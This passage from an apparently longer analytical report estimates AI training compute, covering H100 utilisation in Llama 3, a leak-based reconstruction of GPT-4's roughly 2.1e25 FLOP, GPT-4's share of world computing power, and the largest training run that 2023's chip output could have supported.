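which matches the total Meta reports. Including attention would raise it to about 4.1e25.

The model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, gives training times for all three sizes of the model and puts the largest at 30.84 million H100-hours, equivalent to 78 days on 16,384 chips. At peak speed, the chips could have done

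**30.84e6 × 3,600 × 989e12 ≈ 1.10e26 FLOP**

in that time. Dividing the first number by the second gives a utilisation of 35%, or 37% with attention included.

Meta's own figure of 38–43% is the speed while the job was running normally. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta measured for the main configuration on 16,384 chips, the run would have taken 67 days, not 78. Failures and restarts explain much of the gap, since Meta says only that the job spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. The card's total may also include some work after the main run. The supply ceiling is speed multiplied by calendar time, so it should use the whole-run figure of 35%, not the 40% that people usually quote.

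### Where the rest of the peak goes

Some of the loss comes from waiting for memory. An H100 can do 989 trillion FLOP in a second but fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes from its high-bandwidth memory, so it needs to do about 295 FLOP with each byte to stay busy. Multiplying large matrices exceeds that ratio because the chip uses each number many times. Simpler steps, such as adding two lists of numbers, do far fewer FLOP per byte and leave most of the arithmetic units idle.

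Chips also wait for one another. Llama 3's parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, ten times what one H100 can hold. For most of the run, Meta split each layer across the eight chips in a server, split the sequence of layers into 16 stages, and ran 128 copies of this arrangement on different text, using 16,384 chips in total. The copies have to combine their gradients after each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the overhead of one common form of this exchange at 10–15% on only 64 chips. It also states that scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can make the job two to three times slower.

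Splitting a model into stages creates pipeline gaps. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece of text reaches it, and at the end of the step, the stages finish at different times and wait. Developers shrink the gaps by cutting the text into more pieces and giving each chip several short, separate runs of layers. Meta gives the ratio of idle to working time as

**(stages − 1) ÷ (runs of layers per chip × pieces of text)**

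Nvidia's benchmark used 9 stages, 7 runs of layers per chip and 63 pieces, so the gaps added 8 ÷ 441, or 1.8%. With one run of layers per chip, they would have added 13%.

Finally, all the chips have to work in step, so one failure can stop the entire job and send it back to its last saved state. In one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions to the Llama 3 run. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults accounted for 78% of the unexpected ones. A chip that is slow but still working can be worse, because it holds up thousands of others and is hard to find. Throughput also varied by 1–2% over the day because the midday heat slowed the chips.

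### Other runs, and whether utilisation falls as clusters grow

Published measurements range from about 19% to 58% of a chip's peak speed, but the number of chips explains little of the spread. *Deep Ignorance* reports 558 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 56%, on 128 H100s. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports only 19–21% for some small Turkish language models trained on up to 400 H100s. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49% for Meta's first LLaMA model, from Meta's report that each chip processed about 380 tokens a second.

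| Run | Chips | Format | Utilisation while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% |
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2,048 A100 | 16-bit | 49% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 8,192 H100 | 16-bit | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 38–41% |
| Nvidia's 50-step test | 576–2,304 H100 | 16-bit | 54–55% |
| Nvidia's 50-step test | 576–2,304 H100 | 8-bit | 43–44% |
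| *Deep Ignorance* (2025) | 128 H100 | 16-bit | 56% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | 32,000, type not stated | 8-bit | 20% if H100s |
| *Mecellem Models* (2026) | up to 400 H100 | 16-bit | 19–21% |

Comparisons within one model are more informative. When Nvidia went from 576 to 2,304 chips, its 16-bit utilisation fell by less than one point, but it also quadrupled the amount of text in each step. When Meta doubled its chips from 8,192 to 16,384 and kept each step at 16 million tokens, utilisation fell by two points. Each copy of the model then had half as much text to process per step, so by the formula above the pipeline gaps took up a larger share of the time. The lowest Llama 3 figure, 38%, comes from a late stage of training on much longer texts, not from adding chips. Utilisation while the job is running therefore falls only slowly with size, at least up to 16,384 chips.

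Lost time is the bigger problem for very large clusters. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) gives 99% effective training time on a cluster of thousands of chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives 95–97% for a job at Meta on about 32,000 chips. That is higher than the figure for Llama 3, which was trained on half as many, so improvements in software and repairs had more than made up for the larger cluster.

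At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes and the time to restart at 10, which leaves 8 minutes in every 18, or 44%, for training. They changed the method so that a failure takes only one copy of the model offline while the others keep training. This cut the stall after each failure to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80%. If the chips ran at 40% utilisation between failures, utilisation over the whole run would be about 18% with the old method and 32% with the new one.

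The 44% may be too pessimistic as a general rule. The 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At eight chips to a server, the same rate would stop a 100,000-chip job about every 50 minutes. With a 10-minute restart, even the old method would leave 80% of the time for training. An 18-minute interval means each server failed nearly three times as often. Still, a developer in 2023 or 2024 would have had neither the new recovery method nor Meta's later repairs, so a run on 100,000 chips could easily have fallen below 35%. All of these measurements come from runs with far fewer than a million chips.

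### One H100 for one year

A year has 31.5 million seconds. At 35% utilisation, one H100 does

**989e12 × 0.35 × 31.5e6 ≈ 1.1e22 FLOP a year**

or 3.0e21 in a 100-day run. By the same calculation, an A100 does 3.4e21 FLOP a year and a TPU v4 does 3.0e21.

A reasonable range for utilisation is 30% to 45%, which gives 9.4e21 to 1.4e22 FLOP a year for an H100. A developer who matched Llama 3's 40% while the job was running but lost a quarter of the time to failures would average 30%. Reaching 45% would require PaLM's efficiency and almost no lost time. Nvidia's 54% is too high to use here because it comes from 50-step tests, which last about 15 minutes and leave little time for failures.

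## Leaks and reconstructions: the compute behind GPT-4 and its share of the world total

Training GPT-4 probably took about 2.1e25 FLOP. OpenAI has never published a figure, so outsiders reconstructed this one from leaked details of the training cluster. GPT-4's share of the world's computing power ranges from 0.007% to about 4%, depending on how that total is estimated. The two most useful estimates are that the cluster made up 1–4% of the Nvidia AI chips in use in mid-2022, and that the run used about 0.2% of the computation that 2023's H100s could do in a year.

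### The leaked cluster

In July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that they had gathered details of the model from "many sources". The article was for SemiAnalysis's paying subscribers, but its numbers circulated in summaries. One summary, *GPT-4 Tokens*, puts the training compute at about 2.15e25 FLOP, using roughly 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation.

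The hardware figures do produce that total. At 312 trillion FLOP/s each, 25,000 A100s have a combined peak of 7.8e18 FLOP/s. With the middle of the range for time (95 days, or 8.2 million seconds) and a utilisation of about a third, the run comes to

**25,000 × 312e12 × 8.2e6 × 0.33 ≈ 2.1e25 FLOP**

Using 90 days and 32% gives 1.9e25, and using 100 days and 36% gives 2.4e25.

Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP and says it based the estimate on the hardware and the length of the run. It seems to have used the same inputs, 25,000 A100s and 95 days. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) takes 57 million A100-hours from Epoch's database, which is exactly 25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours. Sources that repeat the 2.1e25 figure should therefore not be counted as separate confirmations.

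Some accounts of the cluster differ. *A Really Big Computer* (2023), a blog post, gives 25,000 A100s running for about 90 days but a total of 3e25 FLOP, which would require nearly 50% utilisation. *Slowdown After 2028* gives about 24,000 chips. The oddest variant comes from SemiAnalysis itself, in *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), which keeps the 2.15e25 FLOP and the 90 to 100 days but cuts the cluster to about 20,000 A100s. The smaller number is not a typing error, because the peak speed given, 6.28e18 FLOP/s, is right for 20,000 chips. A cluster that size would have needed 40–44% utilisation to finish in time. At the leaked 34% or so, it would have completed only 1.7e25 FLOP.

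They do not explain the change. Since the total stayed the same when the chip count fell by a fifth, SemiAnalysis may have calculated the total from the size of the model rather than the hardware.

The leaked utilisation is low partly because of what *GPT-4 Tokens* calls "an absurd number of failures". The figure therefore seems to cover the whole run, including lost time, so it should be compared with Llama 3's whole-run figure of 35%. For an earlier run on older chips, 32–36% is believable.

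### Checking the total against parameters and tokens

The other way to estimate training compute is to count 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Patel and Nishball put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, and the usual figure for its training data is 13 trillion tokens. Multiplying these gives 1.4e26 FLOP, which is nearly seven times too high.

GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture-of-experts model, so each token goes through only a few of its many blocks of parameters, called experts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of its database documentation that explains compute calculations, counts only the experts that are active for a given token.

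The leak contains a clue to how many that was. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, OpenAI ended up training on batches of 60 million tokens, of which each expert saw 7.5 million. Each token therefore went to an eighth of the experts. If all 1.8 trillion parameters belonged to experts, a token would have used 225 billion of them, and the run would have taken

**6 × 225e9 × 13e12 ≈ 1.8e25 FLOP**

The true number must be somewhat higher, because parts of the model, such as the attention layers, process every token. A total of 2.15e25 FLOP corresponds to about 276 billion active parameters. The model would have that many if all tokens shared 58 billion parameters and the experts held the rest, which is a reasonable design.

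The token count is less certain. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, repeats the 13 trillion figure but mentions another source that gives 6 trillion. With 276 billion active parameters, training on 6 trillion tokens would take only 1e25 FLOP. Both counts could be right if OpenAI trained roughly twice on about 6 trillion different tokens. In that case 13 trillion is the number to use, because the formula counts every pass over the data.

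The reported memory use fits too, though only just. Patel and Nishball estimate that a model this size needs up to 10.8 terabytes for its parameters and the extra numbers the training method keeps for each one. *GPT-4 Tokens* reports that OpenAI split each layer across 8 chips and the sequence of layers into 15 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 120 chips and the cluster held about 208 copies. At 10.8 terabytes, each chip would have to hold 90 gigabytes, but an A100 has only 40 or 80, so OpenAI must have spread some of the data across the copies instead of storing all of it in each one. The summary suggests that it probably did this with a technique called ZeRO.

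These checks make it less likely that someone invented the numbers or copied one of them wrongly. They are weaker evidence that the numbers are true, because nearly all of them seem to go back to the same leak.

### How wrong the figure could be

Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as the example of a "Speculative" estimate of training compute, because the hardware and training duration come from secondhand reporting. Epoch AI gives estimates with that label a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in each direction, which for GPT-4 runs from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP.

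Epoch attaches that interval to the label and did not calculate it for GPT-4 specifically. The label reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and amount of data is least certain. Both ends of the interval are hard to believe. Even with no idle time, 25,000 A100s could do only 6.4e25 FLOP in 95 days, so reaching the top would require ten times the reported hardware or ten times as long. The cluster would have reached the bottom in about three days.

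If the leak is right about the general scale, the range narrows to between 1.5e25 and 3.4e25 FLOP, assuming 20,000 to 25,000 chips, 90 to 100 days of training and Epoch's typical utilisation of 30–50%.

One hint comes from the start-up Inflection, which said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. It had reported 1.0e25 FLOP for the previous version, Inflection-2, and Epoch AI assumes that the newer, better model took at least as much, which would put GPT-4 at 2.5e25 FLOP or more. But Inflection had no obvious way of knowing OpenAI's number and may have used the leaked one. Benchmark scores don't help much either, because when Epoch used them to estimate compute for models whose compute it already knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

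In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* of how well the company's base models, including GPT-4, predict text, but OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart of these measurements and added that he would still love to see it with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Readers cannot work out the compute from the prediction scores alone, because better data and methods also improve them.

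### All the computers in the world

In February 2024, after reports that Sam Altman was seeking $7 trillion, Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten how much of the world's computing power GPT-4 had needed and its successors would need. He took 1e21 FLOP/s for all the computers in the world and 1e25 FLOP for GPT-4. At that rate, the world's computers could have trained GPT-4 in 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, which he rounded to two. He assumed that OpenAI took six months and concluded that it had used about 1/2000 (0.05%) of the world's computers. He warned that all his numbers were very rough.

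The leaked figures give a larger share of the same total. A run of 2.1e25 FLOP in 95 days averages 2.6e18 FLOP/s, which is 1/390 of the world total of 1e21 FLOP/s. That share is probably too low, because it compares the speed GPT-4's chips achieved with the peak speed of the world's computers. The peak speed of GPT-4's chips was 7.8e18 FLOP/s, or 0.8% of the total, about sixteen times Alexander's answer.

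However, his total for the world was too small. By Epoch's count, Nvidia sold 1.006 million H100s and H800s in 2023. At 989 trillion FLOP/s each, they have a combined peak of

**1.006e6 × 989e12 ≈ 1.0e21 FLOP/s**

One year's sales of a single generation of one company's chips therefore matched his figure for every computer on Earth, and older chips were still running. Epoch AI's older series for Nvidia's data-centre chips stood at 1.8e21 FLOP/s in January 2024, the month before the post. A total of 1e21 FLOP/s would have been about right for Nvidia's data-centre chips alone a year earlier.

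Including more kinds of computer raises the world total further. AI Impacts' figure of 4e21 FLOP/s for graphics chips and TPUs in early 2023 leaves out ordinary processors and most of the computing hardware in phones. GPT-4's cluster had about 0.2% of that 4e21 FLOP/s. Adding the missing hardware would reduce the share, so Alexander's 0.05% may not be far off. If so, it is because he underestimated both the cluster's speed and the world total, and the two errors partly cancelled.

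### The AI chips installed in 2022

Comparing GPT-4's cluster with the AI chips that existed at the time is more informative than including devices such as phones, which could not help to train it. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, so a 95-day run would have started in about May. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's data-centre chips had a total capacity of 5.3e20 FLOP/s in April 2022 and 7.0e20 in July, mostly from the A100's generation. GPT-4's cluster had a capacity of 7.8e18 FLOP/s, which was 1.5% of the April total and 1.1% of the July total.

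The real share of Nvidia's chips was probably higher, because Epoch's older series seems to overcount A100s. Epoch divided Nvidia's revenue by chip prices and used a list of known AI clusters to decide which chips the money had bought. The list covers only about 20% of the spending and focuses on large clusters, whose owners tend to buy the fastest chips. Much of the rest of Nvidia's revenue would have come from cheaper ones.

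The newer sales data supports this suspicion. It records 147,645 A100s for early 2022, whereas the older series grew by 1.1e20 FLOP/s between January and April, equivalent to about 350,000 A100s. If the older series overstates the whole stock by the same factor of 2.4, GPT-4's cluster made up between 2.7% and 3.5% of the corrected stock. This assumes that the newer figure covers one quarter, like the rest of that dataset, and that the error in that quarter is typical of earlier years. A range of 1–4% allows for both the original and the corrected stock.

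Counting Google's TPUs would lower the share again. Epoch leaves them out of its series for lack of data but thinks they may provide as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips. If that was true in 2022, GPT-4's share of all AI chips was half its share of Nvidia's.

The cluster's 25,000 chips equaled a sixth of the A100s in the early-2022 sales figure. A developer ordering that many would have been a very large customer for one quarter, even though the chips were a small part of everything Nvidia had already sold.

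### A year of arithmetic from 2023's chips

At 1.1e22 FLOP a year each, the 1.006 million H100s and H800s sold in 2023 could do

**1.006e6 × 1.1e22 ≈ 1.1e28 FLOP**

GPT-4's training compute of 2.1e25 FLOP is 0.19% of that. Including A100s, TPUs and an allowance for other makers raises the year's output to 1.4–1.5 million H100-equivalents, which lowers GPT-4's share to a little over 0.13%.

This share is much smaller than the 0.8% from dividing peak speeds, although both figures compare the same run with the same H100s. GPT-4's cluster ran for 95 days, while the new chips are assumed to run for a full year. If the new chips also ran for only 95 days at the same utilisation, they would do 2.9e27 FLOP, and GPT-4's training compute would be 0.7% of that.

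### Two larger estimates from 2023

*GATE* (2025), a paper presenting an economic model of AI automation, cites two much higher estimates of the world's compute. AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated about 1e29 FLOP. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, put AI hardware at no more than 1e22 FLOP/s, or about 3e29 FLOP over a year. *GATE* itself reduces the total from about 1e29 to 1e28 FLOP, which is close to what 2023's H100s could do in a year.

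Steinhardt's figure is about what AI Impacts' estimate implies. Running at 4e21 FLOP/s continuously for a year gives 1.3e29 FLOP, between 11 and 12 times the 1.1e28 above. A factor of four comes from counting all existing graphics chips and TPUs, including those in gaming computers, instead of one year's H100s. The remaining factor of 2.9 comes from assuming that every chip runs at its peak all year instead of at 35% of it.

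Barnett estimated the world's stock of AI hardware from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia dominated the market and was taking in about $15 billion a year from data centres. Its revenue had grown by about 21% a year since 2012, and chips had improved quickly over the same period, so older purchases added little to the total. He concluded that the world's AI hardware was equivalent to less than $75 billion worth of H100s. At $30,000 each, $75 billion would buy 2.5 million H100s. To reach 1e22 FLOP/s, each would have to deliver 4e15 FLOP/s, which is the H100's advertised speed for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, or four times its 16-bit peak.

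A commenter questioned the $75 billion figure. He suspected that Barnett had divided $15 billion by the growth rate of 21.3%, which gives $70 billion, and said that the calculation should account for Nvidia's market share. Dividing by the growth rate makes sense if sales have grown at a steady rate for a long time, because all previous years' sales then add up to the latest year's sales divided by that rate.

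Barnett replied with a fuller calculation that started from Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue, $4.28 billion. He worked back ten years, assuming that revenue had grown by 4.95% a quarter and performance per dollar by 7%. He got $56 billion, or $70 billion after adjusting for Nvidia's 80% market share. The commenter redid the calculation and got $35.4 billion for Nvidia, and Barnett agreed that his own version was probably wrong. With the same adjustment for market share, the corrected total is about $44 billion.

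The correction affects the estimate less than the choice of peak speed does. At $30,000 each, $35.4 billion would buy 1.18 million H100s, with a 16-bit peak of 1.17e21 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's older series gives 1.15e21 FLOP/s for Nvidia's chips in July 2023. The match is partly luck, given the doubts about A100s in that series, but it suggests that Barnett's method was reasonable and that his estimate was large mostly because he used the 8-bit speed with sparsity.

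Barnett's original 3e29 FLOP is nearly 29 times the 1.1e28 from 2023 sales, and the whole gap can be accounted for:

- He counted the hardware from every year, which he put at the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s instead of 1 million (a factor of 2.5).
- The speed per chip was for 8-bit numbers with sparsity (a factor of 4).
- The yearly total has every chip running at that speed without a break (a factor of 2.9).

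He described his figure as an upper limit, and it is a valid one. At 16-bit speed, the world's AI chips probably did not reach 1e22 FLOP/s until about 2025, when AI 2027 put the stock at 10 million H100-equivalents. Treating the limit as an estimate of available compute would wrongly suggest that GPT-4 used 0.007% of the world's compute and that the chips of 2023 could support a training run 15,000 times as large.

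### Choosing a share, and the room to grow

| What GPT-4 is compared with | GPT-4's share | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI chips in use in mid-2022 | 1–4% | How much of the AI hardware of the time did one run tie up? |
| Peak speed of the H100s and H800s sold in 2023 | 0.8% | How much faster could a cluster of the new chips be? |
| The arithmetic those chips can do in a year | 0.2% | How many GPT-4s could a year of their work train? |
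| All computers | 0.2% or less | How large was the run beside computing in general? |

OpenAI used a small share of the world's AI chips to train GPT-4, so it could still increase its training compute faster than the world made new chips. A developer using 1% of the world's AI chips could, in principle, grow its training run a hundredfold by acquiring the rest. One already using half could only double its run this way, and after that could grow only as fast as chip production allowed.

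On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander assumed from the cost of earlier GPT models that each generation would need about 30 times the compute of the one before. If GPT-4 used 1/2000 of the world's computers, GPT-5 would need 1/70, GPT-6 about half, and GPT-7 fifteen times as many computers as existed. The comparison with the H100s Nvidia sold in 2023 puts GPT-4's share at 0.8%. At the same growth rate, the next generation would need about a quarter of those chips, and the one after it would need seven times as many as were sold.

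Alexander also assumed that the supply would grow tenfold every five years, which was too slow for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, a rate that would give 64-fold growth in five years.

Money did not look like an obstacle at first either. Patel and Wong argued that even hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run was trivial for companies like Google and Meta, and expected several of them to train models on supercomputers worth over $100 billion. A more modest cluster would already have been a big step up from GPT-4. Patel and Nishball put the servers for 100,000 H100s at more than $4 billion. That is a tenth of the Hopper chips sold in 2023, and its 16-bit peak is about 13 times that of 25,000 A100s. (They make it 31.5 times, but they compare the H100's 8-bit speed with the A100's 16-bit speed and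 start from 20,000 A100s.)

OpenAI had used few of the world's chips, but the rest were unavailable because other companies owned them or had already ordered them. Patel and Wong thought the real barrier to larger models was the cost of serving users, not the cost of training. Large clusters were also hard to house. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts, and according to Patel and Nishball, no single data-centre building had room for a new installation of that size in June 2024.

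## Combining the inputs: the largest training run that 2023 output could support

Using a range for each input leaves the central estimate of the supply ceiling at about 3e27 FLOP, the same as the first-pass figure. For a developer with 10–40% of the chips, the ceiling is 3e26 to 1.2e27 FLOP. Even a developer that had bought every chip would probably have fallen short of 3e27 FLOP, because keeping a million chips working on one model requires methods for handling hardware failures that Meta and Google did not describe until 2026.

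### Low, central and high cases

The low case uses half a million chips, close to the Financial Times forecast from the summer of 2023. The high case uses 1.3 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's count for Nvidia and Google together. The run lasts between 60 and 270 days, the range Epoch AI assumed in 2024.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 0.5 million | 1.0 million | 1.3 million |
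| Utilisation | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| Length of run | 60 days | 100 days | 270 days |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.7e26 | 3.0e27 | 1.3e28 |
| Multiple of GPT-4 | 37 | 142 | 640 |

The high case is about 17.5 times the low one because the estimate multiplies three inputs, which vary by factors of 2.6, 1.5 and 4.5.

Reaching either extreme requires all three inputs to be at the same end of their ranges. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the usual way to combine them is to square the logarithm of each factor, add the squares and take the square root. That gives a spread of about 6 instead of 17.5, or roughly 1.3e27 to 8e27 FLOP. The high case is even less likely because very large clusters lose more time to failures, which would make 45% utilization hard to reach.

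Changing one input at a time, with the other two at their central values, shows which matters most:

| Input changed | Result at the bottom of its range | Result at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.5e27 | 3.9e27 |
| Utilisation | 2.6e27 | 3.8e27 |
| Length of run | 1.8e27 | 8.1e27 |

The length of the run affects the result most, but the developer chooses it. With the length fixed at 100 days, the range narrows to between 1.3e27 and 5.0e27 FLOP, and the chip count becomes the largest source of uncertainty. The bottom of that range is hard to believe because it assumes half a million chips, too few to account for Nvidia's revenue.

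Nvidia sold about enough Hopper chips in 2023 for the central case, so the run wouldn't have to combine H100s with A100s and Google's TPUs. Mixing them would repeatedly leave the faster chips idle while the slower ones finished. However, 116,000 of the Hopper chips were H800s for China. Without them, 889,000 H100s could have done 2.7e27 FLOP in 100 days.

### What sets the length of a run

Nothing physical stops a developer from training one model for years. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out why it would be a mistake. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. An early start gives the chips more time to work, but a later start lets the developer buy better chips for the same money. If the computing power a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, the compute available by the deadline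 is proportional to

**e^(g × start time) × (deadline − start time)**

This is largest when the run lasts 1/*g* years. Sevilla and colleagues put *g* at 0.281 for hardware alone, which gives a run of about 3.6 years. Progress in training methods shortens that considerably, because developers usually fix the method when they start. A method that needs half the compute has the same effect as chips that are twice as fast, so the rate at which methods improve adds to *g*.

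Epoch AI later updated the yearly rates of improvement to 3-fold for training methods and 1.35-fold for hardware. The natural logarithms of these rates are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's uncertainty range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

For example, a developer with a deadline one year away could start at once and get 12 months of work at today's efficiency. Waiting 3.4 months would leave 8.6 months, but each would yield about 1.5 times as much work, for a total equivalent to 12.8 months at today's efficiency. A developer who misjudges the best length by a few months loses little. A 100-day run just before the same deadline would achieve 71% of the maximum.

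Rising budgets can be another reason to wait. In the 2022 analysis, they cut the best length for a training run to 6.5 months if the developer has to keep the same chips throughout. Most of that effect disappears if the developer can add new chips partway through, which Epoch AI thinks is possible with some engineering effort. Renting changes the problem more, because a developer who needs only a small part of a cloud company's capacity does best to wait until close to the deadline and then rent a huge number of chips briefly. Nobody could do this with a whole year's chip output.

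The theory fits the supply ceiling imperfectly, because the number of chips is already fixed. The only reason to delay a run is to wait for better training methods, and if those improve threefold per year, the best run length would be about 11 months. The high case of 270 days is therefore reasonable in theory. Actual runs were shorter, at about 95 days for GPT-4 and 78 for Llama 3. One reason is that nobody knows how fast methods will improve, so it is risky to commit a cluster for most of a year. Another is that bugs can force a developer to discard part of a run.

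According to Epoch AI, training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and it expects them to reach the useful limit around 2027. In a separate forecast of power use, it expects run length to grow only 10–20% a year through 2030, because developers want to try new ideas quickly. For a run on 2023's chips, 100 days is close to what developers were doing at the time.

### How many of the chips one developer could get

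The largest buyers each got roughly 15–25% of 2023's Hopper chips, which is within the 10–40% that Epoch AI assumed. Epoch cited, as an example, a report that Meta had bought a quarter of the H100s shipped to major companies in 2023, but that share excludes smaller buyers. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* compares 150,000 H100s each for Meta and Microsoft with output of around 1 million H100-equivalents, which makes each company's share 15%. Microsoft's share rises to 24% with the higher estimate of 240,000 chips.

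| Share of a million H100s | Training compute in 100 days | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0e27 | 142 |
| 40% | 1.2e27 | 57 |
| 24% | 7.2e26 | 34 |
| 15% | 4.5e26 | 21 |
| 10% | 3.0e26 | 14 |

The other chips went to companies that had their own uses for them. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Inflection were all training competing models. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Oracle bought H100s to rent out, and giving all of those chips to one customer would have broken contracts with many others. Meta also needed chips for its recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram.

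A developer could not use all of its chips for training, because some had to serve users. Epoch AI suggests that about 80% could go to training new models. The argument seems to be that a developer should use about as much compute to run a model as it used to train it. If the next training run is four times as large as the last, serving the current model takes one fifth of the total compute. For a developer with 24% of the chips, setting aside that fifth reduces the training run from 7.2e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP.

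The 80% is a rule of thumb and may be too high for 2023, when OpenAI's priority for extra capacity was serving users. Developers also need chips for the many small test runs they do before a large one.

### When the chips were ready

The chips produced in 2023 could not all have worked together until about the end of February 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show that 442,000 of the 1.006 million Hopper chips (44%) reached buyers in the last three months of 2023. Buyers had to install them in data centres, connect them and find the faulty ones, which takes weeks to months.

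If installation took two months, a 100-day run finishing by the end of 2023 would have had to start in late September, using chips delivered by late July. Assuming even sales within each quarter, about 320,000 chips had been delivered worldwide by then, a third of the year's total. Together they could have supported a run of just under 1e27 FLOP.

A run on all of them could have started around the end of February and finished in early June, or in late November if it lasted 270 days. But by the end of March, Nvidia had sold another 550,000 H100s and H200s, and a developer able to buy a whole year's output would surely have wanted these too. The run that exactly matches 2023's output therefore measures supply rather than what anyone would have planned.

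### Moving data between a million chips

Developers have made training runs larger mainly by adding chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* cites the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models follow, which was trained on 8 chips for 12 hours. Llama 3 was trained on about 16,000 chips for two months.

Dividing the same work among more chips eventually becomes less efficient, because each chip has smaller matrices to multiply. Doubling every dimension of a matrix multiplication requires eight times as much arithmetic but only four times as much data. Smaller multiplications therefore need more data for each FLOP, and the chips spend more time waiting for it.

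One remedy is to process more text in each training step, but this has a limit. Each step uses a batch of text to estimate how the parameters should change, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. Once the estimate is good enough, extra text adds little. In a simple model of this effect, the progress made by one step is

**maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)**

At the critical batch size, a step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises this only to two-thirds, for twice the arithmetic.

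Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, combined these effects in a simulation that searched for the fastest way to divide a model among a given number of chips. When H100s trained a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a three-month run passed 2e28 FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, the threshold was 7e28 FLOP. The dense-model threshold was slightly higher for A100s, at 3e28 FLOP, because the H100 does arithmetic about three times as fast as the A100 but its network connections are only twice as fast.

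A three-month training run also has a hard limit of about 2e31 FLOP. A model's layers have to run in order, and so do its training steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication and its communication, so a step through 100 layers with four multiplications each takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips there are. A large enough run needs so many steps that these delays alone use up the three months.

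The central case of 3e27 FLOP is about a seventh of the 2e28 threshold. A three-month run of 2e28 FLOP would need at least 2.6 million H100s even if they all ran at peak speed, and that is twice as many as in the high case. The high case's 1.3e28 FLOP is closer to the threshold, but that run takes nine months, and the threshold rises with the square of the time available.

This margin depends on several assumptions. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that chips never fail and that a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Their simpler calculation, which gives the same threshold for the H100, uses batches of 4 million tokens and models with 100 layers. The threshold is proportional to the square of the batch size and inversely proportional to the square of the number of layers, so they consider it accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100. If it is ten times too high, the central case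 would already be past it. Utilisation would then fall gradually. Past the threshold, doubling the number of chips reduces utilisation by about 16–21%, so the larger cluster is still faster.

The batch assumption looks conservative compared with the batch sizes developers used. Meta trained Llama 3 with batches of 16 million tokens. The model's 126 layers offset only part of the benefit of the larger batch, so the formula gives a threshold that would be about ten times higher. OpenAI reportedly used batches of 60 million tokens for GPT-4.

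In the central case, a dense model trained with 3e27 FLOP would have 5 trillion parameters and need 100 trillion tokens at the 20-to-1 ratio. With batches of 4 million tokens, each step would process only four tokens per chip and have to finish in about a third of a second. With batches of 60 million, a step could take 5 seconds. Finding enough text would also have been a problem, since Epoch AI put the largest known training datasets in 2024 at about 15 trillion tokens.

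More recent evidence points to even larger batches. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025, extrapolates from a finding that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training data. It gets a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. The same rule gives about 250 million for a run on 100 trillion. If that is roughly right, moving data would not have prevented a run on a million H100s.

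### Failures

Failures would have been a much bigger problem. At the rate Meta estimated for 100,000 chips, a million chips would have a failure every 1.8 minutes. If each restart took 10 minutes, a job that stopped for every failure would make almost no progress. Even at the lower rate from Meta's 32,000-chip job, a million chips would have a failure every five minutes.

Restarts also get slower as clusters grow. In tests by Salpekar and colleagues, setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

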